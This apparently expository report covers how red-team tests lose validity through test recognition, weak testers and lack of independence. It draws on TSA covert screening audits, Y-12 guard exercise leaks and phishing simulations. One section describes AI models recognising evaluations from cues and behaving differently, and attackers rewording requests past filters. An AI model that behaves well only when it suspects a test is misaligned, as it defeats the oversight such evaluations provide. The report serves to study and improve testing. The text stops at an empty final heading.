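# Independence and realism in red teaming: why testers should be unannounced and act like motivated attackers

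## What a red-team test measures and who is meant to know about it

A red-team test is an authorised attack on a defence. People or programs play the attacker so that its owner can learn how well the defence would work against a real attack. Airports, nuclear sites, banks and AI companies use such tests.

In an airport red-team test, a tester posing as a passenger joins the queue at a checkpoint with a simulated bomb in a carry-on bag. The bag passes through an X-ray machine, and a screener who sees something odd in the image can search the bag or swab it for traces of explosive. The test is recorded as caught if the screeners find the device and as missed if the tester carries it through towards the gates. The detection rate is the share of tests that end in a catch. According to *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Transportation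 Security Administration (TSA) counts a catch when screeners recognise the threat item and keep it out of the area beyond the checkpoint.

The owner, however, wants to know the chance that the defenders would stop a real attacker on an ordinary day. Real bombs reach checkpoints too rarely to measure this directly, so it has to be estimated from tests. In fiscal year 2016, TSA ran 280 tests at larger airports of one scenario, assembled explosive devices in carry-on luggage. If those tests were independent, the margin of random error on the detection rate was at most about six percentage points either way, and more tests would have narrowed it. Errors that all the tests share are a bigger problem, because running more tests doesn't correct them. For example, screeners may know the tester's face, or the device may be hidden less well than a competent terrorist would hide it.

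### The parties and what each of them knows

The usual definitions come from cyber security, mostly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European Central Bank (ECB). They are not fully settled. NIST's *Glossary* warns readers not to take its entries as "official" or "preferred" for any field.

Under NIST's *red team* entry, a red team is a group with authority to imitate what a potential adversary could do to an organisation's security. Its purpose is to show the damage a successful attack would cause and to show what works for the defenders. Programs can now play this part as well as people. The blue team is the defenders. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry adds that they should normally defend over a significant period and in a representative operational setting. (The same entry has an unrelated second sense, in which a blue team is a group that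 reviews a customer's network for weaknesses.)

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a rulebook for attack tests on the live systems of European banks and other financial firms, defines the blue team differently. It includes everyone at the firm and its suppliers who is outside the control team and unaware of the test, so a receptionist who holds a door open for a tester belongs to it as much as the analyst watching the network. The control team is the small group of insiders who know about the test, manage its risks and keep it secret from everyone else. American usage has no exact equivalent for the control team, but one of the two meanings in NIST's *White Team* entry comes close: a small group with prior knowledge of unannounced red-team activity. In the other meaning, the white team referees an exercise.

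In a covert test, testers work during normal operations without the knowledge of the people they are testing. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* defines covert testing as done without the IT staff's knowledge but with upper management's knowledge and permission. NIST concedes that overt testing costs less, carries less risk and is more common, and that covert testing leaves many vulnerabilities unfound because testers tend to take the easiest way in. It still supports covert testing because system administrators will not be unusually alert, so the results better reflect everyday security.

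The number of people who know about a covert test varies. Before a TSA test, programme managers notify the local police and the airport's Federal Security Director, TSA's ranking official there. Far fewer people know about European financial tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the rules for them, calls for a control team that is as small as possible.

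| Kind of test | Top management | Most other managers | Blue team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced (NIST's "overt" testing) | Knows | Know | Knows, consents and may help to limit disruption |
| Covert (TSA's airport tests, as GAO describes them) | Knows of the programme | The airport's security director knows; others may not | Does not know |
| Hidden from most managers too (ECB tests) | Hears of progress and risks, on a need-to-know basis | Do not know, unless they sit on the control team | Does not know |

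Defenders may work out that they are being tested even when the test has been kept secret. Recognising a test is different from detecting an attack. A screener who finds a simulated bomb and takes it for a real one has detected the attack, while one who finds it because the tester looks familiar has recognised the test, but both are recorded as "caught". The recognition rate, λ, is the share of tests that defenders correctly realise are tests. The unalerted detection rate, p, is the share of attacks they catch when they suspect no test, and the alerted detection rate, q, is the share they catch when they know or suspect one. The owner wants to know p, provided that the tester is as good as a real attacker.

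### Penetration tests, inspections and purple teaming

People use "red teaming" loosely for several activities with different purposes, including penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in a system or a single component. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes a red-team exercise as an extension of penetration testing that also examines whether the organisation can defend itself effectively, and notes that penetration testing may be largely laboratory-based. A locksmith who reports that a lock is easy to pick has done something like a penetration test, while a red team would also find out whether anybody notices a burglar picking it. European law uses the term "threat-led penetration test" for a secret attack on a firm's live systems, modelled on the real attackers likely to target that firm. This report counts that as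 a red-team test.

An inspection, which NIST calls an examination, consists mainly of reading: policies, system settings, firewall rules, logs. It shows how the owner means the defence to work, and NIST judges it likelier than testing to expose weaknesses of policy and configuration. It cannot show what a tired screener does at the end of a shift. (TSA's "Inspection" office, confusingly, carries out covert tests.)

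In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work together openly, attack by attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) requires it in the closing phase, after the secret attack is over and the blue team has learned of it. The two teams review the attack and try alternatives that the testers had no time for. During the secret phase, the ECB allows a limited form of purple teaming only as a last resort, for instance when the blue team has discovered the testers and secrecy cannot be restored.

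Purple teaming is meant for learning, and so, to a large extent, is the bank test as a whole. The ECB states that its tests do not end in a pass or a fail. A test follows three or more attack scenarios over at least 12 weeks and is repeated about every three years, which is hardly enough data to support such a verdict. A bank with only a 37 per cent chance of stopping each attack would still stop three independent attacks out of three about one time in twenty. A bank therefore learns mainly where a determined attacker got through and who noticed, whereas airport programmes run thousands of short tests a year and can estimate a rate.

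### Three requirements that come apart

A test result can stand in for the result of a real attack only if the test meets three conditions. The defenders must have no cue that distinguishes the test from ordinary operations or from a real attack (indistinguishability). The tester must match a real attacker in skill, effort, aims and freedom to adapt (attacker realism). The tester must also not depend on the tested party for a job, a fee, the choice of scenario or permission to publish (independence). Discussions of "realistic" or "independent" testing often conflate these conditions, but a test can meet one and fail the others.

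TSA's headquarters tests of 2017 and 2018 came closest to meeting the condition of indistinguishability and no others. The testers had no connection with the airports they visited, and programme managers told GAO that this made it easier to keep the tests secret. However, Security Operations, the office in charge, designed the attacks using its professional judgement, without working with intelligence agencies or using TSA's formal risk assessments. The 2016 risk assessment contained 20 attack scenarios involving the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations planned for fiscal year 2017 tested such a lane. The testers were also not independent. Security Operations had picked them from among airport screeners and supervisors, and the same office reported screeners' detection rates to the White House budget office as a performance measure.

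A purple-teaming session run by a bank's in-house testers can be realistic, but it is neither unannounced nor independent. The testers can reproduce the methods of a known criminal group in detail, and the ECB encourages extreme but plausible scenarios. However, the blue team knows everything about the exercise and helps choose the topics, and the attackers are colleagues.

A test can be independent without being realistic. Suppose an outside firm with no stake in the result scans one of a company's systems for known weaknesses, on a date agreed with the company's IT staff. The firm meets NIST's standard of impartiality, which is freedom from real or perceived conflicts of interest over the development, operation or management of the target. But the IT staff know the scan is coming, and a real intruder would not stick to one system and a fixed list of checks.

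### The argument in premises

The case for secret, hard-driving and independent tests rests on a chain of claims, some far better supported than others.

1. Defenders behave differently when they know or suspect that a test is under way. The European Commission gives this as its reason for secrecy: security staff who knew of a test would probably be more observant and alert than usual, and that would alter the outcome. This is a regulator's judgement, with no measurement attached. The evidence has to come from comparisons of warned and unwarned performance, and from AI models that recognise a test.
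2. The difference mostly helps them to catch the attacker, so that q is higher than p. The same comparisons bear on this, and they also show how large the gap is.
3. Defenders recognise some tests that their organisers meant to keep secret, so that λ is above zero. The evidence here is the cues that have given testers away at airports and elsewhere, together with cases of advance warning and tip-offs.
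4. A real attacker gives no such warning. This is nearly true by definition, although intelligence about a real plot can sometimes put defenders on alert.
5. Those who compile the results count every catch alike. The reported rate is then a blend of p and q, and the arithmetic of inflation turns on how large λ is and how far apart the two rates lie.
6. Testers often bring less skill, time or persistence than a real attacker would. Comparisons of weaker with stronger attackers on the same defence bear on this.
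7. People with a stake in a good result often choose, employ or pay the testers. The evidence lies in how different industries arrange this, and in what happened when outsiders repeated an insider's tests.
8. Therefore the reported rate overstates protection.

The conclusion holds even if some of the premises are false. If defenders do better when alerted, recognising a test is enough to inflate the rate, however skilled the tester is. A weak tester also inflates it, even if nobody recognises the test. Dependence inflates the rate less directly, by letting people with a stake in the results pick easy scenarios or leave out awkward findings, and by giving them little reason to fix the other faults.

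The assumption most open to doubt is that a blue team performs better when it is alert to a test. The ECB's guidance on purple teaming gives several reasons for abandoning secrecy partway through a test, including the risk that a suspicious blue team will stray from its normal response procedures. The team might spot the intruder sooner but not call the police, because it thinks the attack is a test. Its suspicion would then raise the measured detection rate and make its response look worse than it is.

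Testers can also be too strong. The ECB worries that in-house testers know what their employer's alarms can detect, which a criminal generally would not, and TSA's headquarters testers were screeners who knew the procedures. Bank testers may receive a leg-up, meaning access or information that a real attacker could have gained with more time. If the control team gives too much help, the test understates protection. Whether a test overstates protection therefore depends on the balance of several errors, and a particular test could have all the usual faults without overstating it.

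### The tested party in AI

In airports and banks, it is fairly clear who is defending. A test of an AI system may target the model itself, the safeguards around it or the company's staff, and keeping the test secret means something different for each.

When an AI model is being tested, testers place it in a situation where it could deceive a user, help with a crime or get round a restriction, and they record what it does. They want to know how often it behaves acceptably when it has no reason to suspect a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, distorts this measurement just as a guard recognising the tester distorts a checkpoint test. The control team's secrecy does little to prevent this, because the model can usually recognise the test from its contents, such as an implausible story or a conveniently visible password.

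Safeguards include filters that screen requests and answers, and programs that monitor what a model does. The red team plays the malicious user. A simple filter with fixed settings returns the same verdict on the same text whoever sends it, so advance notice of a test makes no difference unless engineers use it to adjust the filter. Advance notice may affect a filter that is itself a language model. For simple safeguards, attacker realism matters far more than secrecy, since a real attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through.

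The staff investigate alerts, close the accounts of abusive users and guard the model against theft. They resemble a bank's blue team, and a warning would probably affect them in the same way. A company that tells them in advance to ignore the red team's accounts can still learn whether its filters work, but not whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

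## How defenders recognise testers

Most of the public evidence that defenders recognise supposedly secret tests comes from airports. TSA staff ran tests in which local role players tried to take knives, guns and simulated bombs past screeners. In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired an outside contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. GAO told the US Senate in 2016 that the contractor's results differed from the local ones at most of these airports, and that screeners had done worse against the contractor. TSA concluded that its earlier figures had probably overstated screeners' performance, partly because local airports had trouble keeping the tests covert.

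TSA officials had suspected this before the contractor started. Some airports had reported higher detection rates than others on the same tests, which could mean better screeners or worse secrecy. The contractor went back to the same airports, so differences between airports cannot explain its lower results. The remaining possible explanations are the testers, their equipment and methods, and the time between the two sets of tests.

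TSA then briefed airport directors on the findings and extended the contractor's work by six months. Partial results from the extension showed a smaller gap. Local managers may have become more careful about secrecy once they knew someone was checking. The gap would also have shrunk if screeners had begun to recognise the contractor's testers.

### Appearance, story and behaviour

In April 2006, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, began covert tests of access controls at 14 airports. They started in Charleston and Savannah, and by the third airport, Jacksonville, somebody had spotted them. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) reproduces the message that then circulated. It described a couple with a stack of false identity cards and boarding passes with altered dates.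 The woman was white, but her card carried a photograph of an East Asian woman. The message wrongly attributed the tests to the Department of Transportation or the aviation regulator, but its writers correctly recognised them as tests. TSA passed the message on to its own staff while eleven airports were still to be tested, though it denies that this compromised anything.

The description covered both the testers and their method. Knowing what the couple looked like helped screeners only against the test, because a real attacker would have been someone else. But a real attacker might well alter a boarding pass, so a screener who checked dates more closely after reading the message would have been harder for anyone to fool, at least until the extra care wore off. New testers would have made the physical description useless, but the auditors would also have had to change their method to get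 around the warning about boarding passes. They could do neither because nobody at TSA told them about the message.

TSA's Inspection office, which redesigned its tests in 2016, now requires testers to have a detailed background story explaining why they are travelling. The story helps them answer a screener's ordinary questions without hesitating, and it has to fit the ticket, the luggage and any companion. No story could have stopped screeners from recognising the Jacksonville testers by the photograph, because the mismatched card was part of the test.

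A tester's behaviour can also look odd because a tester has work to do that a passenger does not. Inspection's testers may have to record when they entered the checkpoint, whether the X-ray operator stopped the belt to look at the bag, and which company made the machine. Few passengers would look for the manufacturer's name. GAO does not report a case in which this exposed a tester, so the risk is inferred from the task. One remedy is to divide the work. In the Inspection tests that GAO described in *Transportation Security* (2008), a team leader watched while other team members carried the threat items. The carrier then has less to remember, but a second person is at the checkpoint with no obvious reason to be there.

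### Testers whom the screeners know

Before the 2016 redesign, some of Inspection's testers repeatedly returned to the same airports. Officials told GAO that this had made screeners more likely to recognise them. Testers must now wait a minimum period, which TSA has not published, before returning to an airport. The rule relies on screeners forgetting testers' faces, and it means that an airport with frequent tests needs many testers.

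Local programmes have a harder problem because screeners are most likely to know the people who are easiest to recruit. When TSA first let airport directors run their own tests, in 2004, the directors used federal employees, such as law enforcement officers and screeners from nearby airports, but struggled to find enough of them. A new programme replaced those tests in 2007, with TSA's compliance inspectors at each airport doing the testing. These inspectors check that airports and airlines follow security rules, so a screener could easily have met one before.

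TSA guidance from December 2016 and January 2017 forbids local teams to recruit testers from the airport under test. To make up the numbers, it also lets them use contractors who support the airport or the director's staff, for example in administrative or maintenance jobs. Teams can follow both provisions because TSA had only 77 directors for about 440 airports in 2018, and many directors could send people from one of their airports to another. A screener at a small airport may still recognise somebody from a larger one nearby.

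Security Operations' headquarters testers mostly avoid being recognised because they come from elsewhere. About 30 people served on six teams, and TSA sent them out weekly. This works much better than using local maintenance staff, but 30 people will eventually become familiar at the roughly 120 large airports where both headquarters and local teams run tests.

### The bag and the bomb

A screener at one airport told GAO that screeners often knew when a local test was under way because officials hid the threat item in the same bag every time. This is one person's account, and GAO did not see the bag being reused. It is plausible, though, because screeners look at bags all day and would remember one that had already held a fake bomb.

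Screeners may also recognise the device. TSA supplies local teams with standard training kits that contain some of the parts for a simulated bomb, including the imitation explosive. Security Operations chose these kits for tests because every airport has them and they are all the same. A screener may therefore have handled the same materials in a lesson, whereas a terrorist's bomb would not come from a kit. In Inspection's earlier programme, team leaders gave screeners a hands-on demonstration of the threat items in debriefings after each round of tests. This is good teaching, but it also helps screeners recognise the next test that uses the same item.

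In inspection, analysts partly deal with this by excluding a result if the screener has been tested with the same item before. They have to write down such rules before testing begins, because anyone who chose them afterwards could find reasons to discard misses and raise the detection rate, or to discard catches and lower it. The rule about repeated items still doesn't exclude results from a screener who has only heard about the item from a colleague.

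Inspection has specialists at headquarters build every threat item and conceal it in the same way in each test, so that differences in results between airports reflect the screeners rather than the bags. But the more alike the tests are, the easier it is for screeners to learn to recognise them. A sensible compromise would be to keep the same features that make a device hard to find, such as its size, materials and position among the other contents, but vary the colour of the suitcase, the clothes around the device and the person carrying it.

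### Timing

Screeners who notice that tests come at the start of the month, or on weekday mornings, can be careful then and relax otherwise. TSA's guidance therefore has local coordinators vary the time of day and the day of the month. The 2007 programme had already set the shares of tests to be run at busy and quiet times.

A classified TSA study found that constant testing made screeners at San Francisco's airport more suspicious and better at recognising bomb components, according to a press account reproduced in Schneier's *New TSA Report* (2007). The screeners were tested several times a day and found about 80 per cent of the fake bombs. Partly in response to the study, TSA began daily covert tests at every checkpoint in the country in 2007.

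If tests are frequent and unpredictable, screeners stay suspicious whether or not a tester is present, so a real bomber would face the same suspicion. The unalerted detection rate, p, therefore rises, and a test that records the increase is measuring a real improvement. The 80 per cent figure from San Francisco may not be evidence of such an improvement. The DHS Office of Inspector General found in its *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) that managers there had arranged for screeners to receive descriptions of testers between August 2003 and May 2004. The press account does not date the tests behind the figure, so they may have taken place during that period.

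### The coordinator at the checkpoint

GAO's auditors watched a local team run three tests at one airport. The TSA official in charge of local testing was standing at the checkpoint, which airport officials said was routine. Screeners found the threat item in all three tests. Three tests at one airport are weak evidence about the country as a whole, but a screener who knows that this official comes to the checkpoint only for tests can recognise a test from the official's presence alone.

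The coordinator could stay away and watch by camera. San Francisco's control room had the equipment for this in the early 2000s, although its staff used it to help screeners pass the tests. They could follow one person through the airport by switching from camera to camera and have a recording ready within about two minutes. Alternatively, the coordinator could spend time at checkpoints on many days when there is no test, until screeners no longer take a visit as a sign of one. This takes staff time, but it needs no new equipment and also works at airports with poor camera coverage.

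### Word of mouth

Screeners learn about a covert test immediately if they find the item, because the tester has to explain that it is a test, and soon afterwards in the debriefing if they miss it. Inspection's managers told GAO that they cannot reliably stop the news from spreading to other checkpoints. Their teams therefore test several checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round.

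GAO watched Inspection do this at one airport, where the team ran two scenarios at each of two checkpoints. At four tests per visit, Inspection's 280 carry-on tests in fiscal year 2016 would have taken 70 visits. A team that stayed all day could run far more tests, but as the day went on, more of the screeners tested would have heard about the earlier tests.

News of tests also spreads between airports, as it did after Jacksonville. TSA later ended its practice of sending undercover teams to several neighbouring airports at roughly the same time, according to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*.

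The police and the airport's security director get advance notice for safety, since officers could hurt a tester carrying a realistic gun or bomb if they mistook the threat for a real one. In 2008, Inspection typically gave the police about half an hour's notice and the director five minutes', with instructions not to tell the screeners. In the tests that GAO observed for its 2019 audit, the team told the director just before starting. Later notice leaves less time for word to spread, but it does not stop a director from warning the screeners immediately.

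### Headquarters teams against local teams

After the contractor's study, TSA made the comparison a permanent check. Every six months, Security Operations gave the local teams a set of scenarios for getting items past screeners on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag and in checked baggage. Each quarter, it chose three of the current scenarios for the headquarters teams to run as well. Managers expected both kinds of team to record similar detection rates across the country if they followed the same instructions. They treated a large gap as a sign of trouble with the local tests, because the headquarters testers were strangers to the screeners and had extra training. TSA set a maximum acceptable gap in percentage points, but keeps the figure secret.

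GAO analysed the records of about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. It divided them into three half-year periods and used only scenarios that both kinds of team had run. It left out tests of enhanced screening, the closer search given to high-risk passengers, because screeners tend to find more in a more thorough search.

In all three periods, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local teams did, both for items on the body and for items in carry-on bags. These gaps exceeded TSA's limit, while results for checked baggage stayed within it every time. The government classifies the detection rates, so outsiders don't know how large the checkpoint gaps were.

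The direction matches that in the contractor's study, and the three local tests that GAO watched fit the same pattern. Screeners caught all three, but there were numerous failures among the 19 headquarters tests that GAO observed at three airports (the exact number of failures is classified). Recognition is an obvious explanation, and TSA acknowledges in its own documents that lapses in secrecy can make results overstate how well screeners perform.

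Screeners might instead have caught more of the local teams' devices because those devices were easier to find, even if nobody recognised a test. About 80 local teams were building their own test bags. The standard kit supplied only some of the parts, and each team had to buy the rest, so bags that were meant to be identical came out different. TSA officials told GAO that such variations can make a device easier or harder to detect.

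Variation between bags could explain the gap only if the local bags were easier on average. That is plausible, because headquarters testers had more training and may have been better at hiding things or staying calm in the queue. Part of the gap would then reflect the testers' skill, and the lower headquarters figure would still be the better guide to how screeners would do against a competent terrorist.

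The mix of airports could also have contributed to the gap. GAO counted local tests at every airport, including small ones that headquarters teams generally do not visit, while TSA's comparison uses only the large airports that both test. If screeners at small airports catch more, GAO's method would widen the gap. The mix is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the contractor also found one in 2015 when it compared results at the same airports, and TSA officials did not dispute the later gap.

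GAO's figures cannot show whether detection rates differed because testers were recognised or because some bags were easier to detect. A crossed trial could, by having headquarters testers carry some bags built by local teams and local testers carry some built at headquarters. If the detection rate depended mostly on who built the bag, construction would be the main cause. If it depended mostly on who carried the bag, the main cause would be recognition or the tester's skill. Assigning the bags at random would prevent a team from keeping its best ones for its own testers.

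### Why checked baggage was different

GAO does not explain why checked baggage met the standard, but one reason may be that those tests remove most of the cues screeners could get from people. The tester hands the bag to the airline at the ticket counter, and TSA's screeners examine it afterwards. They don't have to see the tester or hear the cover story, and a coordinator standing at the passenger checkpoint would not alert them.

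If that is the reason, it supports recognition as the cause of the checkpoint gap, because local teams built the checked bags too, and easier bags should have produced a gap there as well. However, checked baggage screening depends more on machines. At many airports, an explosives detection system measures the physical properties of objects in the bag and raises an alarm automatically. It may respond in much the same way to a carefully hidden device and a carelessly hidden one, so differences in construction may matter less than at a checkpoint. A person still has to investigate the alarm, and a reused suitcase could give the test away. The checked-baggage results therefore favour recognition only modestly.

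These results also show only that the two kinds of team got similar rates. If screeners recognised both kinds of test equally often, or if both kinds of team used devices that were too easy to find, the rates would match but both would be too high. The same limitation applies at checkpoints, where the headquarters rate is probably closer to p than the local rate is, but may not equal it. Screeners may sometimes have recognised headquarters testers too, in which case the gap between the two rates would understate the effect of recognition.

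### What TSA did about the gap

Each quarter, Security Operations reported the local teams' screening results to the White House budget office. At checkpoints, those results were the higher ones. In October 2018, TSA told the office that it was reassessing the quality of those data and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

From fiscal year 2018, TSA also made the gap part of the annual appraisal of airport security directors and their regional superiors. Officials said that the gap had generally narrowed between the second half of fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018, though at checkpoints it remained above the limit. A director can narrow it honestly by making local tests more secret or making the test bags harder to screen. But the gap would also narrow, and the director's appraisal would improve, if screeners got better at recognising the headquarters teams.

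The programme manager agreed with GAO that local results needed better quality control, but said the office lacked the resources. GAO replied that some improvements, such as clearer guidance and more standard parts for the bags, would be fairly cheap. It recommended reviewing everything in local testing that might affect secrecy or consistency. DHS accepted the recommendation and expected to finish the work by the end of July 2019, GAO (2019) later testified. Meanwhile, TSA had begun moving Security Operations' covert tests to Inspection, the office with the stricter methods, although both sets of tests were to keep their old procedures through fiscal year 2019.

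### Simulated phishing emails

Companies run a similar test on their own staff by sending simulated phishing emails, fake messages that try to get the reader to open an attachment or type a password into a false login page. The security team counts how many people fall for them and how many report them. Employees can sometimes recognise these tests by technical cues. Gophish, a free program for running such exercises, by default writes its own name into each email's header, the block of routing information that most mail programs hide. An employee who knows this can create a rule that moves every such message into a folder, then report them all without reading any. Testers can remove the label by altering the program. Reusing the same web addresses and message templates can also give testers away, as reusing the suitcase does, and the remedy is the same.

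Here too, someone who spots the test may warn colleagues in a group chat, and everyone who reads the warning will do better than they would have alone. If the company sends one message to the whole office over several days, the later results partly measure how fast the warning spread. Sending different messages at the same time reduces this problem, as simultaneous tests do at an airport.

Whether the company should suppress the warning depends on its wording. A company would hope to see "This email looks like a scam" during a real attack, so a test that prevented that warning would make staff look more vulnerable than they are. A warning such as "This is the IT department's test again" wouldn't help anyone against a criminal, and may teach people that strange emails are harmless. The company needs to keep colleagues from discussing the email if it wants to know how an individual would react,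 but should let them talk and record what they say if it wants to know how the whole office would cope.

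## Advance warning and tip-offs

Defenders sometimes know about a test because someone told them. A manager who wants a good score may pass on the testers' plans, or a supervisor may hand out test questions as study material. Safety notices, which airport directors and police routinely receive, can also spread beyond the people who need them. There are good reasons for a few insiders to know about a secret test, but the result is less reliable if they tell the people being tested. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal departments, have investigated such leaks at nuclear sites and airports.

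### The Y-12 exercise of June 2003

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons, takes old weapons apart and stores enriched uranium. Its guards defend the site against mock attackers in live exercises. Each exercise cost $50,000 to $85,000, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), so the site simulated attacks on a computer and used live exercises to check some of the simulations.

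On 26 June 2003, guards from the contractor Wackenhut won all four attack scenarios they faced, although simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager became suspicious and called in the inspector general, whose staff found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before. Accounts conflicted over who had let them.

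The two guards denied that this had affected what they did or the directions they gave others. The order of the targets was still secret. However, when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would let a guard recognise which scenario had begun and so know what the attackers planned to do next.

The inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable. They did not show that the leak had caused the wins. The simulations might instead have underrated the guards, which is the kind of error that live exercises are meant to reveal. But once two defenders had seen the plans, nobody could tell which explanation was right.

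### What other guards alleged

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had leaked test plans since the mid-1980s, under a series of contractors. Managers allegedly told guards which building and wall the attackers would go for, what their target was, and whether they would stage a diversion first. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, managers allegedly disclosed the building, the target, the exact number of attackers and the location of the diversion. The guards reportedly had about three weeks to prepare a special plan.

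Witnesses also said that guards prepared for exercises by parking trucks where they could shoot from behind them, and that one guard would follow the mock attackers on their preparatory tour of the site. Managers replaced weaker guards with better ones and kept six or seven extra armed guards on stand-by. Some guards allegedly tampered with the laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots by taking out the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

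The inspectors found this testimony credible and compelling, but neither they nor the witnesses could produce documents to support it. Two Wackenhut employees named by witnesses denied ever leaking plans. They said the company trained guards at the site's most vulnerable points, which the exercises also targeted, and that a colleague who didn't know this might suspect a leak. That could explain why guards practised at the right building, but not how they knew the number of attackers.

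Two of the allegations have some support from people at the company. A Wackenhut official had admitted to the Energy Department that past exercises had used stand-by guards. The company's remedy was to record where guards were at a given moment and start the exercise with only those guards, in those positions. One of the two accused employees knew of past tampering with the laser equipment and said the company had taken corrective action after catching someone. A broader claim, that guards at Y-12 heard about every drill in advance, has much weaker support. POGO, a watchdog group, attributed it to an anonymous source in *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New* and had been unable to verify it.

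### A test paper used as training material

After an intrusion at Y-12's uranium store in July 2012, the Energy Department sent a team to test the guards' skills and knowledge. At about 11 pm on 29 August, a member of the team found a copy of the next day's written test, with the answers, in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how test questions reached guards before the test. The testers had sent the questions by encrypted email to "trusted agents", insiders who are allowed to see test material in order to check it. One agent, at the company that ran the plant, forwarded them to a manager at the guard contractor, WSI-Oak Ridge, who was not a trusted agent. The manager sent them to two officers. One officer returned comments, then emailed the questions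 to the shift captains as a study aid a week before the test. Captains forwarded them to lieutenants, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards.

WSI-Oak Ridge staff all said they had not meant to cheat. Supervisors said they had overlooked the heading marking the document as a test, and that its questions resembled ones they already used to prepare guards. The inspector general had no direct evidence of cheating but doubted these accounts. The officer's email had warned against a guard having the questions "in hand during an audit", but a copy the company later submitted lacked those words. The officer claimed to have considered altering the email, decided against it, and then printed the altered version by mistake. The company dismissed the officer. The inspector general could not determine whether the altered copy was a mistake or a cover-up.

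Teaching guards the answers is harmful because a written test only samples what they need to know, and a guard who has memorised the sample may know nothing else. In this case the testers rewrote the test before any guard took it, so the leak produced no false scores. The inspector general attributed this to luck. A senior official of the plant's operating company said he had handled test material in the same way at another high-security site.

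The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for Y-12, blamed a contractor official for abusing the role of trusted agent. The inspector general replied that the contractor had the test because federal officials often knew too little about guard work to check the questions themselves.

### The Energy Secretary's bodyguards

Managers also confused testing with training in the small unit that protects the Energy Secretary. Its agents had to take an unannounced test each year on responding to a duress alarm. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Mismanagement of the Department of Energy's Executive Protection Operations* (2013) found that managers had warned agents the day before. In 2011 they also ran a "pretest" on how the unit's security room worked, which they regarded as training. In 2012, two agents told the evaluator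 they didn't know all the procedures. By the agents' account, the evaluator then coached them. The evaluator called this guidance but confirmed giving them a copy of the procedures.

The evaluator also reported things that had not happened. The 2012 results described agents walking through the corridors to show how they would use cover, although the evaluator had called this off because visitors were nearby. In the 2011 results, two agents received credit for working together, although only one had taken part.

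The inspector general accepted that managers had misread the no-notice rule and called the compromise inadvertent, but could not establish why the evaluator had misreported the results. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative news organisation, the department replied that "protection operations are not at risk" and promised a new evaluation system with tests twice a year. The compromised tests could not support the claim that operations were not at risk, since their purpose was to find out whether the agents were ready.

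### San Francisco's control room

The tip-offs at San Francisco's airport began with a plan for handling security breaches. In February 2003, a breach emptied the largest terminal and disrupted more than 40 flights, at an estimated cost of $800,000. Later that month, journalists ran unauthorised tests at the checkpoints. TSA's deputy director at the airport then arranged for the control room to be told when official tests were starting and to tell checkpoint supervisors. Managers told the DHS Office of Inspector General that they wanted the control room to react at once to a breach.

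From August 2003, control-room staff also tracked testers on camera and on foot, and broadcast their descriptions and locations to the checkpoints. Knowing that a test had begun might help staff avoid a needless evacuation, but screeners did not need the tester's description for that. Federal testers came three times in August and September 2003 and again in May 2004, the month the broadcasts stopped.

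TSA's local managers denied ordering the broadcasts and said that Covenant, the private company that employed the screeners and control-room staff, was responsible for any that took place. Covenant's staff provided evidence that a TSA manager had given the orders verbally. San Francisco was part of a trial of private screening, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *US airport officials cheated on screening tests*, officials there were trying to show that Covenant's screeners were at least as good as TSA's. The broadcasts sometimes described how testers had hidden their items.

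The broadcasts ended after a Covenant employee refused to make them and urged the company's managers to step in. Until January 2005, supervisors still heard when tests were starting. Under a new rule, TSA then told the control room about tests but forbade it to tell the checkpoints.

The documented tip-offs cannot explain why San Francisco's screeners missed only 20 per cent of fake bombs, while those in Los Angeles missed 75 per cent and those at Chicago O'Hare 60 per cent. Ervin (2007), a former DHS inspector general, suggested in *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin* that tip-offs might account for the difference. But testers obtained these figures between late 2005 and autumn 2006, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Screeners Not Finding Most Fake Bombs* (2007), after the broadcasts and the notices to supervisors had both ended. This timing strengthens the case that San Francisco's constant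 testing had made its screeners better.

### The email of April 2006

The message describing the couple at Jacksonville began with airline security staff and spread among airport directors before reaching TSA headquarters. On 28 April 2006, a TSA duty officer retitled it "Notice of Possible Security Test" and sent it to 388 staff. The head of Security Operations had it recalled within 14 minutes, but the DHS Office of Inspector General found that at least 187 people had read it. Four of them worked at airports the auditors had not yet tested.

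TSA administrator Kip Hawley told Congress in *Oral Testimony of Administrator Kip Hawley on Covert Testing* (2007) that there had been "no tip off and no cheating" and that the sender of the email had not known about the auditors' tests. Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007) reported that Hawley conceded that sending the email was a mistake. TSA also argued that airport police had spread the word first and that the duty officer was legitimately concerned that the couple were impostors.

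The DHS Office of Inspector General did not believe this, because nobody at TSA had alerted the FBI or TSA's own intelligence staff to a couple planting bombs on aircraft. That failure is weak evidence against the duty officer, who may have passed the warning on without much thought, but stronger evidence against the senior officials who knew about the tests, recalled the email and never told the auditors.

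### What each warning revealed

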